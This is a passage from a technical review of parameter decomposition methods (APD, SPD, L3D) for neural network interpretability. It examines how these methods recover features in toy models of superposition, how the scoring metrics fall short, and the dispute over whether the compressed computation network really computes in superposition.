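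Additivity may also seem to fail when mechanisms share weights. Suppose that task A uses the weights $a + s$ and task B uses $b + s$. The full network has weights $a + b + s$, but adding the weights for the two tasks counts $s$ twice. The solution is to make $s$ a third component, which the network uses for both tasks.

Shared ReLU neurons are a more serious concern, because a neuron's response to one signal depends on its other inputs. If an active mechanism sends 1 to a neuron and the inactive ones together send −0.3, the neuron outputs 0.7. Removing the inactive mechanisms raises the output to 1. The mechanisms' effects can add up only if such contributions are small or later steps filter them out.

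Theoretical constructions of computation in superposition show that this is possible. Braun and colleagues cite two, by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) and by Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons. The network's weights are the sum of the weights for the separate functions, and removing the unneeded ones changes the output by about as much as the noise already in it. The developers also argue from information theory that a network cannot hold more independent mechanisms than it has parameters. A $2 \times 2$ matrix stores only four numbers, so it cannot contain thousands of separately adjustable mechanisms, even if thousands of feature directions pass through it.

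These arguments show that networks *can* be built additively, but not that training produces such networks. The toy model of superposition hardly tests the assumption, because each entry of $W$ belongs to exactly one column matrix. Braun and colleagues found that the assumption held approximately in their network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, but Bhagat and colleagues dispute that this network computes in superposition.

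The VPD language model, which was trained on a realistic task, provides some evidence about additivity. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed random amounts of the subcomponents that VPD had marked as unneeded, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. Additivity thus holds roughly for typical ablations of this model, but the adversarial searches show that it fails badly for some others.

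## Recovering features in the toy model of superposition

Parameter decomposition has had its clearest success on the toy model of superposition, where APD and SPD both return pieces that closely match the columns of $W$. The significance of this result depends on why the columns count as the correct answer and how we measure the match.

### The columns as answer key

Braun and colleagues take the column matrices $Z^{(c)} = W_c e_c^\top$ as "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth because, as described at the start, they meet the criteria for a good decomposition. Strictly speaking, mechanism $c$ also includes the $c$-th bias, but both methods treat all the biases as one component that is always active.

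In the SPD paper of June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues make the firmer claim that the ground-truth mechanisms "should be" these matrices. The uniqueness derivation given earlier supports this claim where its assumptions hold.

A method that finds the column matrices also finds the features, since each matrix contains its feature's direction $W_c$ in the hidden layer.

### Two scores for direction and size

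Let $P_1, \dots, P_C$ be the pieces that a method returns (components for APD, subcomponents for SPD), $P_{c,j}$ the $j$-th column of piece $c$, and $n$ the number of features. The mean max cosine similarity is

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_c \frac{P_{c,j} \cdot W_j}{|P_{c,j}|\,|W_j|} .$$

For each feature, it takes the piece whose $j$-th column points most nearly in the direction of $W_j$. Call that piece $c^*(j)$. The mean L2 ratio then compares the lengths:

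$$\mathrm{ML2R} = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{|P_{c^*(j),\,j}|}{|W_j|} .$$

Both scores are 1 for the column matrices. The two papers report the following values:

| Target network | APD direction (MMCS) | APD size (ML2R) | SPD direction (MMCS) | SPD size (ML2R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

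If every column were off by the same angle, APD's direction scores would correspond to errors of 3.6° and 5.1°, and SPD's to errors of less than 2°.

In two dimensions, chance alone can produce a high direction score. Twenty rank-one matrices with random directions would score about 0.98 on average, because one of them usually points close to any given column. In ten dimensions, fifty such matrices would score only about 0.66, so the results for the larger network are stronger evidence.

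### Where the missing length goes

APD's components are about 11% too short in the small network and 6% too short in the large one. Braun and colleagues find that the components add up to $W$, so the missing length must be in other components. They suspect the cause is a conflict between the penalty on singular values and the loss that compares outputs. Interference makes the target network's output noisy, and components can reproduce some of this noise by each including small amounts of other features' mechanisms.

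The penalty on singular values is enough to favor such spreading, as we can check on the ideal pentagon, whose columns have length 1.170. Suppose we shorten the first column of $P_1$ by 0.1. We can restore the sum by adding a small multiple of $-W_3$ to the empty first column of $P_3$ and the same multiple of $-W_4$ to that of $P_4$, because $W_3 + W_4$ points exactly away from $W_1$. Each addition has length 0.062, and all the matrices keep rank one. The singular value of $P_1$ falls by 0.1, while those of $P_3$ and $P_4$ rise by less than 0.002 each. For equally frequent features, the penalty therefore falls by almost the full amount removed from $P_1$, and only the output loss opposes the change.

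Shrinkage of this size distorts the model's output. The toy model uses $W$ twice, so a column at 0.893 of its proper length scales the product by $0.893^2 \approx 0.80$. With feature 1 set to 1 and only its own component kept, the pentagon's output at position 1 would be 0.81 instead of 1.09.

SPD's pieces keep their length because, as noted earlier, its loss has no penalty on singular values.

### How much tuning the result needed

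Braun and colleagues describe APD as "very brittle" on the small network. To get their result, they had to compute attributions from the sum of APD's components instead of from the target network, a change that did not help in other settings. They attribute the brittleness to heavy interference between five features in a plane. Chrisman and colleagues likewise expect L3D to make smaller errors in higher dimensions, which have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions.

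The number $k$ of components that APD may use per input also had to be chosen carefully. In *41*, a podcast episode, Filan (2025) asked Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, how they had chosen it. Sharkey answered that they knew the ground truth of their toy models and could search for values of $k$ that produced it. The developers thus used the ground truth both to help set up APD and to score it. Their result shows that some setting recovers the columns, but not that a user who didn't know the ground truth would find them.

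For the small network they used $k = 0.211$, although 0.25 features are active per input on average. The pentagon's measurements may explain why a value below 0.25 works. A feature produces an output only if $1.37x$ exceeds 0.282, which requires $x$ to be above about 0.21. Feature values are uniform between 0 and 1, so about 0.20 features per input affect their own output. In the 40-feature network $k$ was 1, although two features are active on average, so APD could keep a separate component for only about half of the active features. A low $k$ encourages components that handle two features each, as Braun and colleagues found in their network with 100 functions.

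Sharkey also explained why APD should settle on one component per feature. If two components respond to feature 1, one will usually have a slightly higher attribution. When the limit $k$ allows only that one, training adjusts it to reproduce the output alone. This raises its attribution on later inputs with the same feature, and the other component gradually drops out.

SPD replaces $k$ with a weight on the importance loss. Bushnaq and colleagues used 0.003 with power $p = 1$ for the small network and 0.0001 with $p = 2$ for the large one, and expect that many other values of $p$ would work. They report that SPD needed less tuning than APD and that the result is robust to different training seeds, which determine the starting point and the sampled data. In deeper toy networks, however, they found that results were sensitive to the seed. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*,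 a summary by the company where SPD's developers now work, acknowledges that the method "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings.

### An identity matrix in the hidden layer

Bushnaq and colleagues' variant with a hidden identity matrix, mentioned earlier, has the form

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b) .$$

The extra matrix does not change the computation. It was added to test for feature splitting, a problem with methods that explain a layer using a dictionary of sparse features. Larger dictionaries tend to produce ever finer features, even if the layer only applies a linear map. Parameter decomposition should avoid this because the pieces must sum to the original matrix.

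With five features in two dimensions, the expected answer is seven subcomponents, five for the columns of $W$ and two for the identity. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix and returned the expected seven, with the rest close to zero. For the network with 40 features and ten dimensions it returned $40 + 10$. The scores for $W$ stayed high:

| Target network with hidden identity | SPD direction (MMCS) | SPD size (ML2R) |
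|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD failed on this variant, which Bushnaq and colleagues call "unmanageably difficult" for that method. This may be partly because $k$ is hard to choose. An input to the small network needs 0.25 column matrices on average, counting every active feature. The identity adds 0.23 if it forms one component and 0.45 if it forms two, so the right $k$ depends on how many components the identity forms, which the user doesn't yet know.

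As noted earlier, subcomponents that are always needed together have no single correct basis. The identity's two subcomponents in the five-feature network do not quite meet this condition. We can choose them so that feature 1 alone uses only the first and feature 2 alone uses only the second, which lowers the average number of subcomponents used per input from 0.45 to 0.37. But we could do the same with any two of the pentagon's five corners, so ten pairs are equally good.

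The table reports MMCS and ML2R only for $W$, and both would be misleading for this matrix. If SPD split the identity into components along the diagonal directions, the components would still sum to the identity, but both scores would be 0.71 when the identity's columns were used as the ground truth.

### Wrong decompositions with perfect scores

The scores can also be too lenient. For each feature, they use one column of the best-matching piece and ignore that piece's other columns and all the other pieces. Suppose a method returns the pentagon's whole $W$ as a single piece. Its $j$-th column is exactly $W_j$ for every $j$, so both scores are 1.000 even though the method has not separated the features.

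Extra pieces don't lower the score either. We can add to the five column matrices a piece $W_1e_2^\top$, which sends feature 2 to feature 1's corner, and its negative. The seven pieces still add up to $W$, and each true column still has its perfect match. Decompositions with the correct number of rank-one pieces can also score perfectly and be wrong. The altered column matrices described earlier, whose extra entries cancel in the sum, are an example. Deleting just one of their supposedly unneeded pieces changes the output.

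A stricter measure would pair each piece with at most one column matrix. It would add up the squared differences within the pairs, count every unpaired piece and every unpaired column matrix in full, and divide by the squared size of $W$. Using the pairing with the smallest total gives these values:

| Decomposition of the pentagon's $W$ | Pieces | MMCS | ML2R | Error after pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
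| The five column matrices | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $W$ undivided | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Columns plus $W_1e_2^\top$ and its negative | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Columns with extra entries that cancel | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Columns, with the first split into two halves | 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last row shows a duplicate that does affect ML2R, because the best-matching piece for feature 1 has only half the right length. The cause can't be determined from the score, however, since shortening all five columns by 10% would also give 0.9.

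Besides these two scores, the evidence for SPD in the small network includes a plot of the pieces by Bushnaq and colleagues. The five large pieces each contain a single column, and the others have negligible size, which rules out every wrong decomposition in the table. SPD's pieces also have rank one, so they can merge two features only if the features' columns are parallel. APD's components in the 40-feature network aren't restricted this way. A low $k$ makes merging a real possibility there, and we can't tell from a direction score of 0.996 whether it happened.

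### Why this is an easy case

The input distribution makes the features much easier to recover. In the five-feature network, 90% of the nonzero inputs contain exactly one feature, so nearly every informative input shows one column in isolation. In the larger network, only about 31% do, but the features are still independent, so none depends on another the way "poodle" depends on "dog".

The weights are also easy to divide, arguably trivially so, because each entry of $W$ belongs to one feature. A program that cuts $W$ into its columns would score 1.000 on both measures without training or looking at the data.

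SPD doesn't depend on this convenient layout, though. Suppose we rotate all the inputs by a fixed orthogonal matrix $R$ and replace the first $W$ by $WR^\top$ to compensate. Each weight is now generally involved in several features, and cutting the matrix into columns gives the wrong answer. If we replace each subcomponent $uv^\top$ by $u(Rv)^\top$, every term of SPD's loss keeps its value, because $(Rv)\cdot(Rx) = v \cdot x$ and rotations preserve squared distances. The correct decomposition therefore has the same loss as before, although it might be harder to find with an optimiser that adjusts each weight separately. SPD uses the data to find the input directions that each piece depends on, which the column-cutting program cannot do.

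The objection is stronger against a broader reading of the result. The test contains no hidden ReLU neurons that several mechanisms have to share, so it doesn't show whether a method can separate mechanisms that share neurons. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), parameter decomposition also hasn't been tested against a ground truth with known interference, so it isn't known whether it can separate a circuit's logic from interference between directions.

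## The compressed computation network and its disputed mechanism

Braun and colleagues built a second target network to test whether a method can separate mechanisms that share neurons. The network appears to compute 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons. APD and SPD decomposed one of its two weight matrices differently. Later work found that the network's good performance did not come from the mechanism its designers had in mind.

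### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

The network receives 100 features. Each is nonzero with 1% probability and, when nonzero, takes a random value between −1 and 1. For every feature, the correct output is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, which equals $2x_i$ for positive values and $x_i$ for negative ones.

The input first enters a residual stream, a vector of 1,000 numbers to which the next layer adds its result. An embedding matrix $E$ assigns each feature a random direction in this stream, a column $E_i$ of length 1 that training never changes. The 50 neurons read from the stream through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and write back to it through $W_{\text{out}}$. To obtain output $i$, the network takes the inner product of the stream with $E_i$. Altogether it computes

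$$\hat y = E^\top\big(Ex + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}Ex)\big).$$

The stream already carries a copy of $x$, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU functions. An obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has a squared error of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)^2$, which averages $\tfrac16$ over values between −1 and 1. Averaged over all features, the loss of this naive solution is therefore $\tfrac1{12} \approx 0.083$ per active feature.

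The trained network had a lower loss, about 0.06, and treated all features alike. When Braun and colleagues set a single feature to 1, the corresponding output was about 1.6, compared with a target of 2. Several neurons contributed to each feature, and each neuron contributed to several features. The intended mechanism for each feature was therefore a component connecting it to its own combination of shared neurons.

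Braun and colleagues were unsure whether this was computation in superposition. Theories of computation in superposition predict that the solution depends strongly on how sparse the inputs are, but the researchers suspected that their network's solution depended on sparsity less. Their experiments were more complicated than expected and did not settle the question, so they chose a separate name, compressed computation.

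### Where the two methods agree

To compare components with the target network, Braun and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes to each feature. For feature $i$, the contributions are the 50 numbers

$$(E_i^\top W_{\text{out}}) \odot (W_{\text{in}}E_i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The first factor is how strongly each neuron affects output $i$, and the second is how strongly it reads feature $i$.

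Braun and colleagues trained APD with 130 components because some components stop responding to any input during training. APD found a component for each of the 100 features. These components used the same neurons as the target network, but their contributions were somewhat too small. Braun and colleagues then removed half the components at random. The output changed only slightly when they kept the components for the active features, but the error rose sharply when they removed those as well. Some components also handled part of a second feature, so removing them increased the error more when that feature was active.

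SPD likewise split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that the subcomponents' contributions matched the target network's very closely. They allowed SPD exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, so this run could not have returned more.

The agreement on $W_{\text{in}}$ says less about the network than it may seem to. The 100 columns of $E$ are linearly independent, since random directions in 1,000 dimensions almost never satisfy a linear relation. For each feature we can therefore find a reading vector $d_i$ with $d_i \cdot E_i = 1$ and $d_i \cdot E_j = 0$ for every other feature $j$. On all inputs that occur,

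$$W_{\text{in}}Ex = \sum_{i=1}^{100} (W_{\text{in}}E_i)\,(d_i^\top Ex) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i\, W_{\text{in}}E_i .$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix applied to the stream, and it is exactly zero when its feature is inactive. This holds for any $W_{\text{in}}$, including a random one. A critic made this point in the online discussion of SPD, and one of the method's developers agreed. Finding these 100 subcomponents shows that SPD can identify the input directions from data, but not that the network computes 100 functions.

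The subcomponents are also not unique as matrices. The features occupy only 100 of the stream's 1,000 dimensions, and no input enters the other 900. We can change how the subcomponents read from those 900 dimensions as long as the changes cancel in the sum. With 100 reading vectors and 50 neurons, this leaves $100 \times 900 - 50 \times 900 = 45{,}000$ degrees of freedom. These changes don't affect any output or causal importance, so we can treat the resulting decompositions as equivalent, although a comparison of the full matrices would count them as different.

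### Two answers for the output matrix

APD and SPD decompose $W_{\text{out}}$ differently. APD divided it into about 100 parts, one for each feature. SPD returned 50 subcomponents, many of which were needed even when only one feature was active. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret all 50 as a single component of rank 50, which writes the activity of the whole hidden layer back to the stream. The individual subcomponents looked noisy, but Bushnaq and colleagues regard this noise as harmless because subcomponents that always work together have no preferred basis.

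Bushnaq and colleagues write that they originally considered both answers possible. They now think that SPD's answer is right and that APD went wrong because $k$, the number of components it may use per input, was poorly chosen. Their reasons are that SPD's subcomponents do not partly represent a second feature, that its neuron contributions match the target network better, and that its result agrees with theoretical predictions they had not yet published.

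The neuron contributions cannot settle the dispute. For APD, Braun and colleagues multiplied each component's part of $W_{\text{in}}$ by its part of $W_{\text{out}}$. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied each subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ by the sum of *all* the subcomponents of $W_{\text{out}}$. That sum is very nearly $W_{\text{out}}$ however the matrix is divided, so SPD would score equally well with 100 output subcomponents or one. The comparison also penalizes APD more for shrinkage. If both parts of an APD component are 10% too small, its contributions are 19% too small, while the same shrinkage in SPD's input subcomponents would lower their contributions by only 10%.

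SPD's own answer depends on the weight $\beta_3$ of its importance loss. Bushnaq and colleagues varied this weight and examined which subcomponents were needed when one feature had the value 0.75:

| Weight of the importance loss | Input matrix | Output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Several subcomponents needed for one feature | – |
| Chosen value | One subcomponent per feature | 50 subcomponents, needed together |
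| Too high | One main subcomponent per feature, with importance far below 1 | About one subcomponent per feature, with small importance for others |

At a high weight, SPD's division of $W_{\text{out}}$ thus resembles APD's. Bushnaq and colleagues reject this setting because the reconstruction losses are high, meaning the network no longer works properly under the masks. Someone who did not know the expected answer could also use this reason, as well as their general advice that at least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. Their other suggestion, tuning the method until it recovers already known mechanisms, would be circular for a matrix whose mechanisms are in dispute.

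### What the criteria imply for the output matrix

Mechanistic faithfulness rules out an exact division of $W_{\text{out}}$ into one part per feature, for the same reason as in the earlier example with three features in two dimensions. Let $h_i$ be the activity of the 50 neurons when only feature $i$ is active, with value 1. There are 100 such vectors in 50 dimensions, so at least one of them is a linear combination of the others. If the part of $W_{\text{out}}$ for that feature maps the other vectors to zero, it also maps the feature's own vector to zero.

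We can also work out how far an approximate division would have to depart from the criteria. Suppose that each part writes in the correct direction for its feature, so that $Q_i = (W_{\text{out}}h_i)\,g_i^\top$ for some reading vector $g_i$. If the 50 columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are linearly independent, the parts add up to $W_{\text{out}}$ only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_i g_i^\top = I .$$

The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is $\sum_i g_i \cdot h_i$ on the left side and 50 on the right. Each $g_i \cdot h_i$ is the fraction of feature $i$'s output that part $i$ supplies by itself, so this fraction averages one half. The other half has to come from parts that belong to other features. If we remove half of those parts at random, about three quarters of the output remains on average.

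APD's components may have a higher rank and are not limited to this form, so one component can fully reproduce its feature's output. It must then contain extra terms that act on other features and partly cancel in the sum. APD's training can leave such terms in place, whereas SPD's random masks penalize them. This supports Bushnaq and colleagues' view that 100 parts is the wrong answer, and is a better argument for it than the choice of $k$.

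A third candidate, which neither paper considers for $W_{\text{out}}$, is to split the matrix into its 50 columns, one for each neuron. When a neuron outputs zero, its column contributes nothing and we can remove it. An input that activates 20 neurons therefore needs only 20 columns, whereas it would need all 50 subcomponents if each were a generic mixture of the columns. The choice of basis is arbitrary only if every neuron is active whenever any neuron is. Otherwise, the neuron columns are strictly sparser. Bhagat and colleagues found that $W_{\text{in}}$ is mostly nonnegative with few large entries. This suggests that many neurons respond only weakly to a given feature, so a small penalty on importance could favour the individual columns.

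Braun and colleagues reject neuron-by-neuron descriptions in general as unnecessarily long. For this network, whether such a description is longer than one with a single component depends on the parameter $\alpha$ in the description length and on how many neurons each input activates. The criteria exclude 100 separate parts, but they select the rank-50 component over the neuron columns only under further assumptions.

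### Objections to the result and the developers' replies

The critic in the online discussion considered SPD's result for $W_{\text{out}}$ a failure. In the critic's view, because the parts must sum to the weights, SPD can only find a basis for a linear map if the features are independent, and otherwise returns the whole map. SPD found a basis for the input matrix but returned the output matrix whole. The critic thought that only the output matrix was interesting, since it maps information about 100 features from 50 neurons back to 1,000 dimensions.

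A developer replied that this overlooks the nonlinear steps, because a matrix followed by ReLUs can have more subcomponents than either of its dimensions. They reported seeing this in a very small language model, but called the result preliminary and acknowledged that no toy model in the SPD paper directly showed it.

The developer also argued that an undivided $W_{\text{out}}$ is the expected answer. In a network with a residual stream, reading out each function separately adds a great deal of noise, so it is often best to use the output matrix as a single linear map. The developer had earlier assumed the opposite in a theoretical construction. Bushnaq and colleagues thank Linda Linsefors for correcting that line of work and say that her corrections helped them interpret this network. The expected answer for $W_{\text{out}}$ thus changed between the January and June papers, partly because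 of new theory and partly because of the output of the method being tested.

The critic was not persuaded and still expected one output part per function. But by the argument above, when 100 linearly dependent signals pass through the matrix, no such parts can meet the requirements exactly. Anyone who wants such parts must drop either the sum requirement or free removability, as L3D does when it looks for directions in the gradients.

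### Versions with two and three layers

Braun and colleagues also split the 50 neurons into two layers of 25 to test whether a method can find a mechanism that spans layers. APD, now with 200 components, again found components that matched individual features and used neurons in both layers. The result was less clean than with one layer, and more components handled two features.

SPD decomposed this version and a new three-layer one with 102 features and 51 neurons, which APD had been too sensitive to its settings to handle. SPD again found one subcomponent per feature in each layer's input matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues treat all the output matrices together as one component, of rank 50 in the two-layer network and 51 in the three-layer network. They allowed 400 subcomponents per matrix in the first network and 500 in the second, so the limit did not determine how many SPD found, though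 it might have in the single-layer run.

Each SPD subcomponent lies in a single matrix, so SPD alone does not show that a mechanism spans layers. The researchers used the known features to group subcomponents from different layers.

The sensitivity to random seeds mentioned earlier arose in these two deeper networks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that some starting points may be unfavourable. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions were systematically slightly larger than the target network's. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not occur in the one- or three-layer networks.

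Sensitivity to the seed could have two causes, and comparing the final losses of runs that return different subcomponents would help to distinguish them. If the losses differ, the optimiser has sometimes failed to find the best decomposition, which may still be unique. If the losses are the same, several decompositions are equally good by SPD's standard.

### The mixing in the labels

Bhagat and colleagues questioned the target network itself. They first separated what the neurons have to compute from what the residual stream already provides. Write $N(x) = E^\top W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}Ex)$ for the neurons' contribution. The difference between the correct output and the network's output is then

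$$x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - E^\top E x - N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx - N(x), \qquad M = I - E^\top E .$$

If the columns of $E$ were exactly perpendicular, $E^\top E$ would be the identity and $M$ would be zero. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, so the stream's copy of $x$ is slightly distorted. Setting feature $j$ to 1 adds an error to every other output, typically about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$ in size. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling these errors as well as by computing ReLUs. In effect, training fits them to the label $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$, whose second term mixes the features.

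Each error is small, but there are 99 for each active feature, and their squares add up to about 0.1. For comparison, omitting the ReLU gives a squared error of 1 when the feature's value is 1.

This equivalence allowed a simpler experiment. Bhagat and colleagues dropped the residual stream, trained a plain network with 50 neurons directly on the mixed labels, and varied $M$. They reproduced the original results with an $M$ derived from a random embedding, and got nearly identical results with a random symmetric $M$ not derived from an embedding.

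They then varied the strength of the mixing. The loss fell steadily as the typical size of the entries of $M$ increased from zero to about 0.03, and rose beyond that. With $M = 0$, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing only helped training reach a good solution that would then work without it, which would have left the original interpretation intact. They trained a network on mixed labels and then continued training it on clean ones. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level, so the advantage depended on the mixing still being in the labels.

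The weights also reflect $M$. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The neurons' input and output directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with positive eigenvalues. Without the ReLU, the network is a linear map that preserves about 50 directions and strongly weakens the others, with a sharp drop near the fiftieth. The entries of this map's matrix also correlate strongly with those of $M$.

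Finally, Bhagat and colleagues built weights from $M$ without training, using semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. This method approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones, one of which must have no negative entries. They used the nonnegative factor as $W_{\text{in}}$. The resulting network beat the naive loss for a range of mixing strengths, and its loss fell and rose with the strength much as the trained network's did. But its loss was higher and its weights were less sparse, so the factorization does not fully describe what training found, which is one reason the paper's title includes the word "probably".

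Their analysis also suggests why the original experiments on sparsity were confusing. Networks trained on sparse inputs spread each feature over several neurons, while those trained on dense inputs, with each feature active at least 20% of the time, dedicate one neuron to each of about half the features and approximate the others by a constant offset. Both kinds beat the naive loss at the sparsity they were trained on. Braun and colleagues evaluated each network only at that sparsity, where the change from one solution to the other is hard to see.

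### Why mixing lowers the loss

We can show that clean labels leave almost no room to beat the naive solution. The neurons' contribution $N(x)$ is a weighted sum of 50 fixed vectors, one per neuron, so it always lies in the same 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. Suppose that only feature $j$ is active, with a positive value $t$. The clean label is then $t e_j$, where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. If $P$ projects onto the subspace, the squared error is at least $t^2(1 - |Pe_j|^2)$. Summed over all 100 features, the factors in brackets give

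$$\sum_{j=1}^{100} \big(1 - |Pe_j|^2\big) = 100 - 50 = 50 ,$$

whatever the subspace is. The average factor is therefore one half. Since $t^2$ averages $\tfrac16$ when we count negative inputs as zero, the loss cannot be below $\tfrac1{12}$, which is the naive loss.

When several independent features are active at once, a similar calculation gives a minimum loss of $\tfrac1{12} - p/32$ per active feature, where $p$ is the probability that a feature is active. The $p/32$ term comes from predicting the average value of the ignored features. At $p = 0.01$, it lowers the minimum from 0.0833 to 0.0830. Therefore, no arrangement of 50 neurons could reach a loss of 0.06 on clean labels, whether or not features share them.

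A smaller example with two features and one neuron shows how mixing changes this. Let one feature at a time be active, with the value 1 or −1, and let the label add one third of each feature to the other output. We compare a neuron that serves only feature 1 with one that reads $x_1 + x_2$ and writes equally to both outputs. With the best output weights in each case, the average squared errors are:

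| Neuron | Clean labels | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Serves only feature 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Reads the sum and writes to both outputs | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With clean labels, the two solutions have equal loss. With mixed labels, the input $(1, 0)$ has the label $(1, \tfrac13)$. The shared neuron outputs $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, which is closer to this label than to the clean label, $(1, 0)$. The neuron responds equally to both features but computes only one nonlinear function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$.

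The large network can use the same effect. For positive inputs, the label multiplies the input by $I + M$, which stretches an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $1 + \mu$. Ignoring a direction with a negative $\mu$ therefore increases the loss less than it would with clean labels. The best 50 directions to keep are those with the largest eigenvalues, as Bhagat and colleagues observed in the trained weights. The individual entries of $M$ are only about 0.03, but their combined effect is large. For 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between about −0.73 and 0.53.

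We can estimate the resulting loss for a network whose neurons respond only to positive inputs. Ignoring the 50 directions with the smallest eigenvalues adds about 0.048 to the loss per active feature, and the uncorrected mixing on negative inputs adds another 0.017, for a total of about 0.065. Neurons that also respond to some negative inputs could reduce this total, but the subspace argument gives a lower limit of about 0.057. The trained network's loss of about 0.06 lies between these two values.

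The same estimate also predicts that the neurons add about 0.63 on average to an output whose feature is 1, and Braun and colleagues measured about 0.6. For a random symmetric $M$, it predicts the lowest loss when the entries have a typical size of 0.028, close to the turning point of about 0.03 that Bhagat and colleagues found. Increasing the entries further raises the loss on negative inputs by more than it lowers the loss on positive ones.

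This is why the width of the residual stream matters. Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive solution at that width, whereas interference made narrower networks perform worse. That choice also gave them a nearly ideal amount of mixing. With 100 dimensions, the entries of $M$ would be about 0.1 in size, well above the helpful range.

With clean labels ($M = 0$) and squared error, no network can beat the naive solution by more than a tiny margin, even one that computes all 100 functions with shared neurons. This weakens Bhagat and colleagues' reasoning that the network should still beat the naive solution there if computation in superposition had produced its low loss. Their experiments and the calculation both indicate that the advantage came from the mixing, but the loss doesn't show whether the network also computes some functions in superposition.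 The alignment of the neurons with $M$ is better evidence on that point, and it suggests that the mixing largely determined the solution.

### What remains of the recovery claims

APD and SPD decompose the trained weights, whatever task those weights solve, so Bhagat and colleagues' finding does not make the decompositions false. SPD's subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ still show which neurons each feature activates, and the network still works without the subcomponents of inactive features.

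Braun and colleagues' description of the components needs to change. They say that each component implements $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for one feature, but the neurons that respond to feature $i$ also correct the errors that this feature causes in the other 99 outputs. The contribution score cannot detect this mixing, because it measures only the path from feature $i$ to output $i$, and the mixing occurs entirely on the paths to other outputs. A method could match the target network perfectly on this score without showing that the network was solving a different problem.

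Bhagat and colleagues' analysis most weakens the claim that these methods can separate computations in superposition. The input matrix splits into one subcomponent per feature whatever the neurons compute, and the output matrix does not split into one part per feature. Since the network's advantage came from the mixing, a successful decomposition no longer shows that a method can handle many functions sharing a few neurons. In the online discussion, the developer of SPD accepted that the network was a weaker testbed than they had hoped. The deeper versions are open to the same doubt because they use the same kind of fixed embedding and residual stream, and so have the same mixing term in their labels. However, Bhagat and colleagues analysed only the single-layer network.

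The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes the original result as disputed and reports that the advantage disappears without mixing. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* confirms that training with squared error on clean labels leads to the naive solution, and uses a different loss to train a network that appears to compute in superposition.

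## Networks trained or built to contain a known mechanism

The original compressed computation network was a poor test because its low loss came from an unintended mixing of the inputs, as Bhagat and colleagues showed. To get better test networks, some researchers have since trained a network and then worked out what it learned, while others have written the weights themselves.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

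In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made two changes to the original network. They removed the residual stream, so that the labels are exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with no mixing, and they trained on the average fourth power of the error instead of its square. Their main version also drops the fixed embedding, which leaves

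$$\hat y = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x)$$

with 100 features and 50 neurons. Each feature is active 2% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1.

They expected the fourth power to help because it penalizes large errors more heavily, so ignoring a feature adds more to the loss. We can check this for inputs with one active feature. Suppose that setting feature $j$ to 1 makes output $j$ equal to $g$, the same for every $j$, while some of the signal leaks into the other 99 outputs. The 100 possible output vectors form a $100 \times 100$ matrix, whose rank is at most 50 because the vectors all pass through 50 neurons. In a matrix of rank at most 50, the squared entries add up to at least the square of the diagonal sum divided by 50, which here is $(100g)^2/50 = 200g^2$. The squared diagonal entries account for $100g^2$, so the squared leaks add up to at least $g^2$ per feature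 on average.

The squared error per feature is therefore at least $(1-g)^2 + g^2$, which is never below $\tfrac12$. The naive solution of ignoring half the features also averages $\tfrac12$, in line with the earlier result for clean labels. With fourth powers, many small leaks cost much less than one large error. If the leaks are spread evenly, each is about $0.1g$ in size, and the error is

$$(1-g)^4 + \frac{g^4}{99} .$$

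This has a minimum of about 0.006 at $g \approx 0.82$, while the value for the naive solution is still $\tfrac12$. By the same calculation, sharing is better for every exponent above 2.

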